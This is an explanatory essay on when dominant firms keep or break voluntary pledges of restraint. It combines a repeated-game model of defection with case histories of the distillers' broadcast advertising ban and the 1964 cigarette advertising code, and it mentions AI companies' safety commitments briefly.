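# When Dominant Firms Keep or Break Voluntary Pledges

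## What voluntary pledges are and when breaking one pays

A voluntary pledge is a public promise of restraint that a firm had no legal duty to make and that no authority can directly enforce. American distillers once promised not to advertise on the radio, cigarette makers promised not to aim their advertisements at young people, and AI companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Such pledges matter most when they come from a dominant firm, meaning one so large in its market that its conduct shapes what rivals, customers and governments can do. If a dominant firm keeps its pledge, the public may get much of what a law would have provided, sooner and at less expense, but a pledge that the firm breaks may have served mainly to prevent such a law.

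A firm can defect from a pledge by breaking it, openly or in secret, or by rewriting it until it no longer binds. Rewriting counts as defection because the people who relied on the promise lose the same thing either way. AI laboratories revise their commitments on their own authority, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. The finding came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

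The word "directly" matters in the definition because consumer law can sometimes make a firm indirectly liable for breaking a promise. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has warned that a firm that reneges on its privacy commitments to users risks breaking the law, particularly if it quietly makes a retroactive change to its terms of service. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the FTC could enforce even the promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. This kind of liability is for misleading people, so a firm that plainly announces it will stop honouring a promise from next year seems much harder to hold liable.

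Legislation can also turn a pledge into a duty. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A safety framework is a company's rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding if it finds them. The company still writes the framework, but following it is no longer voluntary.

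### Three kinds of pledge

In *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a survey for the OECD, Börkey and Lévêque (1998) sorted pledges by how much public authorities take part in them. They grouped the promises of single firms with those of whole industries because in both cases businesses set their own targets and compliance rules. But identifying who can punish a breach requires separating the two.

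The simplest voluntary pledge is a promise by a single firm. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* gives the example of McDonald's, which replaced its Styrofoam "clamshell" boxes with paper. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that several AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. A firm writes such a promise alone and can withdraw it alone. Only its customers, employees and investors can make it regret withdrawing it.

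Under an industry code, firms make promises to one another as well as to the public, and a trade association usually writes and polices the rules. This is what people ordinarily mean by self-regulation. Börkey and Lévêque cite a United Nations inventory of 88 such codes around the world, half of them in the chemical industry. They found that the typical code set qualitative aims and made no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. For example, the guidelines of Europe's electricity suppliers open with an undertaking to "interest itself and be involved" in research into efficient uses of electricity, and it is hard to say what would breach it.

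A government can punish a firm that breaks a promise to it, if it chooses to. From 1996 Denmark's energy agency gave energy-intensive firms nearly all of a green tax back if they signed an efficiency agreement, and a firm that failed to follow through had to repay the whole rebate. That arrangement is close to a contract. Far more often, governments accept promises with no penalty attached because they cannot get anything stronger. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, gave up by June in the face of political resistance, and later that year produced a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. The economist Thomas Lyon describes this episode in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) and observes that industry codes in the United States tend to appear when the threat of law is strong, while government-sponsored programmes tend to appear when there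 is hardly any threat. Pledges that governments collect under such weak threats are worth less than they appear. Lyon adds that the prospect of a lenient programme gives an industry more reason to fight a strict one.

### Why firms promise restraint

Most explanations begin with the threat that government will legislate if firms do not restrain themselves. The standard model comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000). In it, firms first choose how much to cut their pollution voluntarily. Citizens see the cut and decide whether to spend time and money organising for a law. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the legislature sets a standard that reflects the pressure from each.

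Such a game is solved by starting from the end. Everyone can foresee roughly what standard a political fight would produce, so citizens compare that standard, minus the cost of fighting for it, with what the firms have already done. Knowing this, the firms cut just enough that citizens have no reason to fight, if this costs the firms less than meeting the legal standard and lobbying would together.

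Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth 100 to citizens and that organising for it would cost them 30. Restraint worth 70 is then enough to stop them from campaigning. If they become better organised and their cost falls to 10, the threat of a law is stronger and the firms have to offer 90. Citizens lose nothing by settling, since 70 without a campaign equals 100 less the 30 for campaigning. Lyon's article in Regulation adds that citizens who find the restraint inadequate can press for a law later, because they still have the political resources they would have used on a campaign.

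That reassurance depends on who acts first. In the model, the firms cut their pollution before the citizens decide. With a pledge, the citizens have to decide before the firms act. If the campaign disbands before they do and starting another would cost 60, restraint worth 40 is enough to prevent a new campaign from then on, and the firms can break the rest of the pledge.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter legal rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, which gives the firms behind a code a reason to recruit widely and admit companies with little scrutiny.

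A second motive is to protect a reputation that firms share. Outsiders can seldom tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they judge the industry as a whole. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes research by Andrew King showing that after each accident in the chemical industry, share prices fell at related companies, whoever was at fault. A careful firm therefore needs the others to improve too, and a joint code is a way of asking them to.

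Firms also make promises to win customers or staff. Michael Lenox, a management scholar who has written with King, notes that boycotts cut revenue, protests make permits harder to get, and a bad reputation makes good employees harder to hire and keep. But Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, also observes that a firm gains by standing out only if outsiders can check that it is better, which they usually cannot. Lyon also thinks that green customers have only a modest influence on firms, and that the savings expected from clean production are modest too. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, once helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37 percent while saving the company $5.6 million a year. It then made similar offers to 65 other firms, and none accepted.

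The remaining motive is to restrain rivals. DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. By the 1980s its patents had long expired and margins were thin. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required production to fall by half by 1999. In 1988, after new evidence of ozone damage, DuPont volunteered to stop all production by 1999, and in 1990 governments tightened the treaty to a full phase-out by 2000. DuPont was ahead of its rivals in substitutes, so it gained the most from a rule that moved the whole market to them. Lyon interprets the promise as a signal to regulators that the goal was affordable, which was more believable than lobbying because DuPont was acting on it.

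A firm with this motive wants its pledge to become law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Some legal minimums for safety can leave both companies better off and the product safer, because each would invest in safety if it could rely on the other to do the same. Such companies therefore have reason to seek regulation. But a weak minimum imposed only on the second company can lead the first to invest less in safety than it would with no law.

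### The arithmetic of keeping a promise

Whatever a firm's motive for making a pledge, breaking it may eventually earn more than keeping it. Economists have studied the same choice in price cartels, where every member profits from the agreed price but could temporarily profit more by undercutting it. Although cartels harm the public and pledges are supposed to help it, no one can go to court to enforce either, so both hold only if firms expect to lose more later by cheating than they gain now.

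Suppose a firm earns k per period while it keeps its pledge, t per period while it breaks the pledge unnoticed, and p per period forever once it is caught. In each period that it cheats, it is caught with probability q. The discount factor δ, a number between zero and one, is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to the firm today. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that δ equals 1/(1 + R) for a firm that can borrow and lend freely at interest rate R.

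Keeping the pledge for ever is worth

K = k + δk + δ²k + … = k / (1 − δ).

Breaking it brings t now. From the next period the firm either earns p for ever, with probability q, or stands where it stood before, with probability 1 − q. The value of breaking, B, therefore satisfies

B = t + δ [ q × p / (1 − δ) + (1 − q) × B ].

Solving for B and requiring that K be at least as large leaves

t − k ≤ q (k − p) × δ / (1 − δ).

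On the left is what one period of cheating adds to profit. On the right is what the firm can expect to lose from the next period onwards, in today's money. Rearranged for δ, the firm keeps its pledge if

δ ≥ (t − k) / (t − k + q(k − p)).

The simplest cartel in Ivaldi and colleagues' report is a special case of the formula. Two firms split a profit equally. If one cheats, it takes the whole profit once, and an immediate price war then reduces profit to zero. The formula gives a threshold of one half, the same as the report's result.

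In this example, a firm earns 10 a year by keeping its pledge. The last column shows each threshold as the highest interest rate at which the firm keeps its pledge.

| Situation | t | p | q | Threshold for δ | Highest interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain detection | 16 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 67% |
| Slow detection | 16 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 17% |
| Large temptation | 46 | 6 | 1 | 0.90 | 11% |
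| Large temptation, slow detection | 46 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Mild punishment | 16 | 9 | 1 | 0.86 | 17% |
| No punishment | 16 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | none |

If detection is certain, cheating brings an extra 6 once and costs 4 a year ever after. Only a firm that values next year's dollar at less than 60 cents would cheat, and few healthy businesses are so impatient. If the chance of detection falls to one in four each year, a cheat collects the extra 6 for four years on average before it is caught. An ordinary company might still keep its word, but one that is short of cash or unsure of surviving might not. In the third case, detection is certain again but the one-time gain is 36. Losses of 4 a year take nine years to match that, even before discounting. With slow detection as well, a firm would keep the pledge only if it discounted the future at less than 3 percent a year, and most investors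 ask for a higher return than that.

If punishment is so weak that the firm earns at least as much after exposure as it did while keeping its word (p is at least k), the expected loss is zero or less and the threshold is one or higher. No amount of patience is then enough to make the firm keep its pledge, because breaking it doesn't reduce the firm's later profits.

At the other extreme, when t is no higher than k, the threshold is zero and the firm has no reason to break its pledge. This case is common enough to distort the record, because a kept pledge is evidence of restraint only if the firm gave something up to keep it. In 1995, German industry promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 percent from its 1987 level by 2005, and it had met most of its commitments by 2000. Resources reports that in cement, the one branch with enough historical data for a comparison, fuel efficiency improved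 about as fast under the pledge as it had over the previous two decades, so the cement makers kept their promise by continuing what they were already doing.

These quantities change over time. Firms tend to make promises when t is low and are tested when it jumps. Ivaldi and colleagues show the effect in cartels whose market alternates between good and bad years. If demand is 50% above average in good years and 50% below in bad ones, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the temptation peaks in good years while the punishment stays at its average level. Rivals can also change k. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that safety spending is a cost competitors can undercut. A firm that keeps spending when its rivals don't therefore earns less by keeping its word. If k drops from 10 to 8 in the first row of the table, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

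The risk that an outsider will wipe out the market also weakens a firm's reason to keep its pledge, because a firm that may not exist next year has less future profit to lose. Ivaldi and colleagues treat this risk as a proportional cut in the firm's discount factor, so a yearly risk of 20 percent would raise a required δ of 0.6 to 0.75. Market growth has the opposite effect as long as it attracts no new competitors, because future profits are then larger than today's.

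### Free riders, laggards and dominant firms

The consequences of breaking a shared pledge depend on the size of the firm. Lenox describes an industry's good name as a collective good, like a fishery, because everyone in the industry benefits from it, whether or not they helped to maintain it. Free riding means enjoying the good name that a shared pledge brings without keeping the pledge. A small firm can stay out of the pledge, or ignore it, and the public will hardly notice. Its p is close to its k, so the formula predicts that it will defect.

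The largest firms cannot count on going unnoticed. Activists target large, visible companies, and if a leading firm walks out, the code will probably collapse and the law it was holding off will be passed. For such a firm p lies well below k. This is how Lenox explains why a few big companies keep supporting a scheme while others free-ride on it. They get a larger share of the benefit and would bear a larger share of the damage if it failed. Pledges are also easier to sustain when the market has few firms. In the simple cartel model the threshold rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.67 with three, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others.

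Yet the same size makes a firm hard to punish. Suppose customers will pay up to 10 for a product, and one company can make it for 2 while its only rival needs 4. If they agree to charge 10 and split the market equally, the cheaper producer earns 8 on each sale. If it cheats and the rival starts a price war, it can still take the whole market at a price just under 4 and earn nearly 2 on each sale. By the formula of Ivaldi and colleagues, its threshold is 0.67, compared with 0.5 if the rival's costs were equally low. If the rival's cost were 6, the stronger firm would earn as much in the price war as under the agreement, and no amount of patience would make it keep the agreement.

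The same reasoning applies to punishments that don't involve prices. Customers with no good alternative will complain but stay, and a government that depends on a firm's products may hesitate to penalise it. Ivaldi and colleagues set a general condition that retaliation must be in the interest of those who carry it out once the breach has happened. Dominance makes that condition harder to meet, even when everyone agrees that the firm broke its pledge.

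Trade associations can do little to punish a member that breaks a pledge. Lenox describes how older communities enforced their rules. New England lobstermen cut the buoys from the traps of those who overfished, and the medieval Champagne fairs expelled traders who broke agreements. A modern association may not damage a member's property, and antitrust law forbids it to organise a boycott or raise a competitor's costs. It can still expel a member, but a firm that expects to be expelled can resign first.

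An association that will not even expel members for breaking its code invites adverse selection, the tendency of a weak scheme to attract the firms that most need cover for poor conduct. Lenox reasons that a member in legal trouble can cite the code as proof that it took due care, and that the public gives it some of the credit better members have earned. Companies with the worst practices are the most likely to need this protection, and if nobody inspects them, they get it without making the effort to comply. Members that joined in good faith may then make less effort too, since they are protected whatever they do. Lenox calls members that join without complying laggards. They do more harm than firms that stay out, because they make membership useless as a sign of good conduct and so reduce what the leading members gain from complying.

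King compares several programmes and concludes that a scheme needs credible sanctions, third-party verification, openness about results, and outsiders who know enough to reward good schemes and punish bad ones. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) supports part of this list with a theoretical model of companies racing to build AI. In the model, punishing every company that takes risks can produce bad outcomes. Letting companies choose whether to pledge, and punishing only those that pledge and then cheat, gives good results in all the short races the model covers. Pledges need this punishment to work, but either other companies or an institution can impose it.

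### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the firm as a single profit-maximiser, but some managers keep promises because they think they should. Lenox expects such managers to be rare and not to last, because shareholders will remove them or competitors with lower costs will drive their companies out of business. He makes an exception for closely held private firms, whose owners may accept a lower return. *Morally Motivated Self-Regulation* models people whose altruism is reciprocal, meaning that it is stronger towards those socially close to them and depends on others doing their part. It finds that organisations that enforce a standard can lead such people to restrain themselves further. On that view, sanctions also reassure people who are willing to comply that others are not taking advantage of them. Managers can also break a promise out of conviction, when they come to believe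 that it now does more harm than good.

The formula also leaves out staff, except for the cost of hiring them, which is included in k and p. Employees know what a firm is doing long before outsiders do. They can object, refuse the work or resign. They can also talk to a journalist, which raises q. How much pressure they can apply depends on how hard they are to replace and whether they agree with each other, rather than on the pledge itself.

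The formula's most troublesome omission is uncertainty about what counts as a breach. Ivaldi and colleagues describe this problem even in cartels, where members may not know whether avoiding price cuts is enough, whether a better product also breaks the understanding, or whether a Christmas promotion would fall within its spirit. Pledges of restraint are vaguer than prices. When a firm has promised to act "responsibly" or to take "appropriate" precautions, outsiders can know exactly what it did and still disagree about whether it broke its word.

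## Liquor companies and broadcast advertising, 1936 to 1996

American distillers did not advertise on radio for sixty years or on television for almost fifty, although no law prohibited it. Two months after national prohibition of alcohol ended in December 1933, the Federal Radio Commission, which licensed radio stations, reminded stations that millions of listeners did not drink and that many children were listening. The National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1934) explained to stations that the commission had no specific authority to regulate liquor advertising. But the commission could call a station to a hearing when its licence came up for renewal, and it promised to do so if a station ignored the reminder. The broadcasters took the warning to cover hard liquor but not beer or table wine.

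Two years later, on 2 January 1936, J. M. Doran, head of the distillers' trade association, the Distilled Spirits Institute, announced that members would stop advertising on radio at once. A trade newsletter, Heinl Radio Business Letter (1936), attributed the decision to an apparent fear that liquor advertisements would reach "immature audiences" and so encourage a return to prohibition. Members already sent their newspaper and magazine copy to the institute for approval. They made up 90 percent of the country's manufacturing distillers, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950), so the pledge covered nearly the whole industry from the start.

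The institute later extended the promise to television, by most accounts in 1948. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* notes that no documented history explains the ban. Elizabeth Board, a spokeswoman for the institute's successor, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), told the paper that distillers had looked at television and concluded, "Oh, this is radio with pictures." Few American homes had a set in 1948, so distillers gave up very little by extending the promise.

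Members kept the pledge for decades. In 1958 a federal tax official told Television Digest that nothing in federal law prevented liquor advertising on the air, but that he had seen "almost none." The main challenge came from Publicker Industries, a Philadelphia distiller outside the institute that had never signed up. In August 1961 it began testing commercials for a bourbon and a blended whiskey. Broadcasting's *Hard liquor advertising on radio-tv* (1961) reported that the bourbon campaign ran on about 30 stations, two of them television. The institute told the magazine that it knew of no breach by a member.

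Even this small campaign brought a threat from Congress within weeks. At the end of August, two senior senators, Warren Magnuson and John Pastore, complained to the National Association of Broadcasters about reports of more liquor advertising. They warned that Congress stood ready to legislate if self-regulation proved "ineffective" (Paisner 1961, *Spirits on the Air?*). Publicker was free riding on the political calm that other distillers' restraint had produced, and those distillers stood to lose if it ended.

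### Why the pledge lasted

Fear of prohibition explains well why distillers first made the pledge. Their business had just become legal again after more than a decade, and they still had opponents. A year after the radio pledge, a bill to ban liquor advertising on radio was before the House of Representatives. Bourbon+'s *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?* counts ten failed campaigns in Congress against alcohol advertising between 1943 and 1958, most of them led by Senator William Langer of North Dakota. A return to full prohibition grew less likely with time, but the senators' letter of 1961 showed that a law against broadcast advertising was still possible.

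That threat also worried broadcasters, and their refusal to carry the advertisements was the second support for the pledge. History Matters, an educational site at George Mason University, traces the refusal to the threats over licences. The broadcasters' association wrote a ban on hard liquor into its voluntary codes. Broadcasters feared that whisky commercials would provoke a law against all alcohol advertising, including the beer and wine commercials they already sold. They seem to have acted more from caution than conviction. When a Wisconsin station announced in 1958 that it would take liquor advertisements, 65 percent of broadcasters surveyed at a Boston conference approved, but only 9 percent said they were accepting them. The association persuaded the station to back down.

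This refusal greatly reduced a distiller's temptation to cheat. A distiller that broke the pledge could advertise only on stations willing to sell it time, and Publicker's experience suggests that these were mostly small. Some larger stations told Publicker's agencies that they saw nothing wrong with liquor commercials but had signed the code. In terms of the repeated-game condition, the broadcasters kept the profit from cheating close to the profit from complying, so the distillers needed little patience to keep their promise.

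Still, broadcasters' refusals cannot fully explain why distillers stayed off the air. In 1958 all three national networks refused liquor ads and 60 percent of television stations subscribed to the code, but only 19 percent of radio stations had formally subscribed, though the association said that nearly all followed its rules. WKTX, a Florida station outside the association, had announced in January that it would welcome liquor accounts. By November its staff told Television Digest, "We haven't had a bite."

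A third explanation is that staying off the air saved distillers money. If advertising mainly moves drinkers from one brand of whisky to another, distillers who all advertise will spend a great deal and end up with roughly the same sales. A joint ban would spare them that expense. Roscoe Starek, an FTC commissioner, made the first part of this argument in a 1997 speech, noting that one brand's gain may be another's loss. But he also pointed out that advertising can persuade drinkers that rival brands are poor substitutes, which lets every firm raise its price. In that case a ban would cost the industry money.

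There is little evidence that distillers stayed off the air as a truce to save money. They kept competing in print, and they spent $87.8 million on advertising in the first half of 1996, according to figures in The Christian Science Monitor. Their silence about a money-saving motive isn't evidence either way, since they would have had little reason to publicize one. A bigger problem for this explanation is that brewers and winemakers never joined the truce. It could save distillers money only while their customers were choosing among spirits, and by the 1990s many were choosing beer.

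### A shrinking market

American spirits sales peaked in 1979 at about 200 million nine-litre cases and had fallen to 135 million by 1996, according to Regulation's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998). Over roughly the same period, beer and wine sales rose 5 percent. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits' share of the alcohol market dropped from 44 to 29 percent, while beer's rose from 45 to 59 percent. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995.

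Industry analysts attributed the distillers' loss of customers to more attention to health, stricter drink-driving laws and a general move to weaker drinks, rather than to television. Most of the loss was in whisky, while vodka, rum and tequila gained share of the spirits market under the same ban. Whether distillers kept the pledge depended on whether they believed that television advertising would help them. Television and radio were the easiest ways to reach the drinkers under thirty whom they most wanted.

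Cable television also gave liquor companies another place to advertise. Cable channels do not need a broadcast licence, so they had much less reason to fear the threat that had first frightened radio stations in 1934. An advertiser could also reach a narrow audience on one channel without a national network's permission.

### Seagram breaks the ban

Seagram, a Canadian company that also controlled the MCA film and television studio, planned its exit from the ban carefully. Regulation describes a 27-page memorandum from autumn 1995 in which Seagram's executives weighed the high price of television time against print. Marketing staff offered evidence that television advertising had raised sales and taken share from competitors for products as varied as Canon cameras and nicotine patches. The executives decided to start with cable and local stations, without announcing that Seagram had left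 the ban. They knew that stations might refuse the advertisements and that regulators might retaliate against alcohol advertising in general. Starting small let the company find out how severe the punishment would be before it had spent much.

In March 1996 a commercial for Seagram's Crown Royal whisky ran on cable during an equestrian event. In June the company took it to KRIS-TV, an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Air Liquor Commercial* (1996) reported Seagram's defence that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions. Other distillers soon began to follow. The importer of Baileys told its agency to ask local stations about carrying liquor commercials, and Sidney Frank Importing did much the same.

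Politicians in Washington objected but did little. President Clinton said in June that he was "disappointed", and Representative Joseph Kennedy proposed a law that would have made the voluntary ban a legal one. The Los Angeles Times article *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reported that the bill had stalled by September. In *44 Liquormart*, decided on 13 May, the Supreme Court had struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. The ruling made any broad restriction on truthful advertising harder to defend. Seagram had written its memorandum and run its first commercial before the ruling, so the ruling cannot explain its decision, but it may well have reassured other liquor companies.

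On 7 November 1996 the eight members of DISCUS's policy board, whose firms sold about 90 percent of the spirits in the country, voted unanimously to end the ban on radio and television advertising. In its own history, DISCUS describes the change as a move to end discrimination against spirits.

Clinton told the industry to "get back on the ban", and the Republican leader in the Senate, Trent Lott, called the vote "a big mistake". Reed Hundt, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), successor to the Radio Commission, urged television executives to reject all liquor commercials. In April 1997 Clinton asked the FCC to explore what it could do. One commissioner, Quello (1997), had already told Congress that the agency had neither the jurisdiction nor the expertise. That July the FCC split two to two on whether to open an inquiry, so the proposal failed.

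The FTC investigated whether alcohol commercials were reaching young people, but it examined three brewers along with Seagram. Its head of consumer protection, Jodie Bernstein, said that "it would be hard to make the case" for treating liquor differently from beer and wine. Starek said in his speech that research on advertising and drinking was inconclusive, and that the agency would need evidence that an advertisement was likely to cause substantial injury. He preferred to try self-regulation first, which left the matter largely to the firms that had just rewritten their rules.

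Those new rules were much weaker. DISCUS recommended that members avoid events where most of the audience was under age, and told them not to use cartoons. In 2003 the FTC found that advertisements for flavoured malt drinks had still reached a substantial number of young people under a 50 percent audience standard in force in 2001 and 2002. The FTC was more favourable about DISCUS's Code Review Board, whose proceedings it judged properly critical.

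### The networks hold out

Broadcasters continued to refuse liquor commercials after the distillers ended their pledge. ABC, CBS and Fox said at once that they would not take them, while NBC advised its stations against them but left the choice to local managers. Several large cable channels, including ESPN and MTV, also refused. Some radio groups announced blanket bans even though they had previously carried liquor advertisements without complaints from listeners. *Regulation* attributes the refusals to fear of a public outcry and of losing beer advertising rather than to social responsibility. Robert Johnson, whose Black Entertainment Television did accept liquor advertisements, suspected that the networks also didn't want to anger Hundt while the FCC was deciding whether to charge them for new digital channels.

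NBC changed its mind about liquor advertising in December 2001, when it agreed to a deal, reportedly worth $2 million, to advertise Smirnoff vodka. American advertising spending fell by nearly 10 percent that year, according to Marketing Week's *Prohibition persists on the airwaves of America*. The campaign began with messages about responsible drinking that carried the Smirnoff name, and ordinary product commercials were to follow. Within days, two members of the House had written to threaten hearings and possibly a law, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Lawmakers denounce NBC's decision on liquor advertising* (2002). The leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees then asked NBC to reconsider. NBC withdrew on 20 March 2002, before any of the product commercials had run. According to MediaPost's *Liquor Ads On Network*, there had been talk of a new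 advertising category worth $100 million, but its value was then $0.

Congress had failed to persuade the distillers in 1996, but it persuaded NBC in about three months. NBC risked losing far more than the Smirnoff money, because it also sold beer commercials and its stations needed licences. Distillers that advertised on cable did not face these risks.

Spending on broadcast advertising grew slowly at first. Before 1996 liquor companies had spent almost nothing on it, apart from firms outside the pledge and a few exceptions such as Domecq, which had advertised brandy on Spanish-language television for years. By April 1998 Seagram's commercials had appeared in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets. But in 2000 magazines still received $289 million of the $385 million that the industry spent on all advertising, according to *NBC tastes of TV's forbidden fruit (cocktail)* (Engle, 2001).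 *Advertising Expenditures on Cable Television* (Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth, 2008) shows that the large increase came later, on cable.

| Year | Spirits on cable ($ million) | Beer on cable ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 5.2 | 122.1 |
| 2002 | 13.9 | 118.5 |
| 2003 | 33.9 | 158.0 |
| 2004 | 66.8 | 232.7 |
| 2005 | 119.1 | 277.4 |
| 2006 | 139.7 | 190.3 |

Spirits went from 3 percent of all alcohol advertising on cable to 38 percent in five years.

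### Did Seagram cause the collapse?

The other members may already have wanted to leave when Seagram broke the ban. Distillers had resented the brewers' freedom to advertise for years, the Wall Street Journal reported in October 1996 that a majority of members favoured repeal, and the vote was unanimous. But both the report and the vote came after Seagram was on the air. A distiller that was content with the ban in 1995 might have wanted it gone a year later simply because a large rival was ignoring it. For that distiller, complying now meant losing customers as well as airtime, and it no longer gave the whole industry a good name.

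For sixty years distillers had assumed that liquor commercials would bring a law, but they could not test this while everyone complied. Seagram ran some, and by the time the board met, the others could see that Kennedy's bill had made no progress. Seagram's exit destroyed the code without bringing on the law that the code was meant to hold off, though a leading firm's exit may normally do both.

Spending grew slowly afterwards, which suggests that members had not been desperate to advertise on television, although the networks' refusal to run their ads and the price of airtime would have limited spending anyway. Seagram's exit is probably why the ban ended in 1996 rather than some years later. Sales had fallen by a third and no law was in prospect, so the other distillers probably would not have kept to the ban for much longer.

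## Cigarette makers and the 1964 advertising code

American cigarette makers wrote their 1964 advertising code in response to a specific proposed rule, whereas the distillers' radio pledge had answered a general fear that prohibition might return. On 11 January 1964, the surgeon general, Luther Terry, released a report in which an advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and chronic bronchitis. The FTC soon proposed to require a health warning on every packet and in every advertisement from January 1965. Sherman (2021), in *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media*, describes two draft warnings, both of which said that smoking could kill.

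The FTC held hearings on its rule in March. Within weeks, the nine major manufacturers announced their own code. TIME reported that year that they had begun discussing one before the surgeon general's report, but only after discreetly checking that the Justice Department would not treat it as an antitrust violation. The magazine called the code "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls.

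The code prohibited companies from advertising in media "directed primarily to" people under 21 and from giving them free samples. Models had to be at least 25 and look at least that old. Companies could no longer use athletes' testimonials or present smoking as essential to social prominence, success or sexual attraction. They could make claims about health or filters only under strict conditions. For example, a company that advertised its filter had to prove a health benefit or disclaim one. It also had to use an accepted method of measurement, but the FTC had not accepted any at the time.

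The enforcement provisions were unusually strong for an industry code. An administrator with no ties to the industry would have a veto over all advertising and could fine a company up to $100,000 for defying it. The companies hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, for the job. The fine was small, equal to less than five hours of the industry's advertising spending, which was about $200 million a year. The veto could cost a company more, because it could block a campaign the company had already spent heavily on.

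### Promises about young people

Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996), in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, reviewed cigarette advertising over the 32 years after the code's adoption and concluded that the companies had regularly violated the spirit and letter of its main provisions. The companies had also quietly dismantled the code's enforcement system soon after adopting it, and they omitted enforcement from the 1990 revision. Throughout, they cited the code as evidence that they promoted tobacco responsibly and needed no further regulation.

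The companies' internal documents are better evidence of whom they meant to reach than reviews of old advertisements, which rely on the reviewers' judgement of what appeals to the young. Dean Krugman, an advertising scholar, examined many of these documents as an expert witness for the US government in its lawsuit against Philip Morris and other manufacturers. His testimony, *Written Direct Examination of Dean Krugman, Ph.D*, compares them with the industry's public statements. In 1972 the industry's trade association, the Tobacco Institute, announced that the code prohibited "advertising, marketing and sampling directed at young people". In 1983 an institute spokeswoman said on national television that the age of maturity for smoking was 21. Yet Philip Morris's five-year plan of March 1985 directed its advertising at smokers aged 18 to 34, especially in magazines and on billboards. R.J.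 Reynolds's 1990 plan for Camel tracked the brand's rising share of smokers aged 18 to 20 after the launch of its cartoon character, Joe Camel. It called growth among younger adults "crucial longer term".

Philip Morris also chose a way of measuring readers that made the code easier to satisfy. During the 1990s it judged whether a magazine was aimed at the young by its subscribers, although its advertising agency had data on who read each title. *Rolling Stone* passed this test, and Marlboro advertised there until June 2000. Philip Morris withdrew when it began to use figures on readers aged 12 to 17. The executive who placed its magazine advertising in the late 1990s testified that nobody had given him objective standards for applying the code's rule on sexual attraction, and he could not give an example of an advertisement that would break the rule.

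The companies' expert, Michael Houston, responded that the code restricted only the media in which advertisements appeared, and that Krugman had wrongly extended it to all marketing. The code's wording partly supports him. Most people aged 18 to 34 are over 21, so a campaign aimed at that group could run in magazines that were not "directed primarily" to people under 21. But the industry had described the code to the public as a promise about marketing, and at least one company understood it broadly. In 1990 a lawyer at Lorillard wrote to a colleague that the industry was renewing its commitment to avoid advertising or promoting to children, and that "children" meant anyone under 21.

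Keeping this promise would have been expensive. A 1986 Reynolds memorandum attributed Marlboro's growth to brand loyalty and the influence of friends, so a company that left young smokers to its rivals might lose them for decades. Violations were also hard to detect, because the proof of whom a company was targeting was in its own files. In a repeated game with such a large temptation to cheat and such slow detection, only an extraordinarily patient firm would have kept its word.

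### How far the advertisements changed

The companies did follow other parts of the code. Calfee (1985), an FTC economist, notes in the working paper *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* that observers widely conceded that the industry was following most of the rules almost as soon as it published them. Testimonials by athletes and other celebrities stopped. Lorillard had to stop calling the filter in Kent cigarettes "Micronite" because the name suggested unusual effectiveness. American Tobacco removed tar and nicotine figures from the packets of its new Carlton brand. The companies had already withdrawn their advertisements from college newspapers and stopped handing out samples on campus.

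These changes barely altered the character of the advertising. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis on the code, examined cigarette advertisements from 1950 to 1965 and found that the code had not changed their main thrust. The FTC told Congress much the same in 1967. In 1964, TIME thought the tattooed Marlboro men might have to be dropped. More than twenty years later, a presentation at Philip Morris credited the Marlboro Man with attracting young people by offering them an image of independence.

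The companies largely gave up footballers and tar figures, which anyone could spot in an advertisement. It was much harder to prove that a cowboy made smoking look essential to success. The companies may also have been glad to give up some of these things, because they had learned in the previous decade that advertising about health could hurt them all.

### The tar and nicotine agreement

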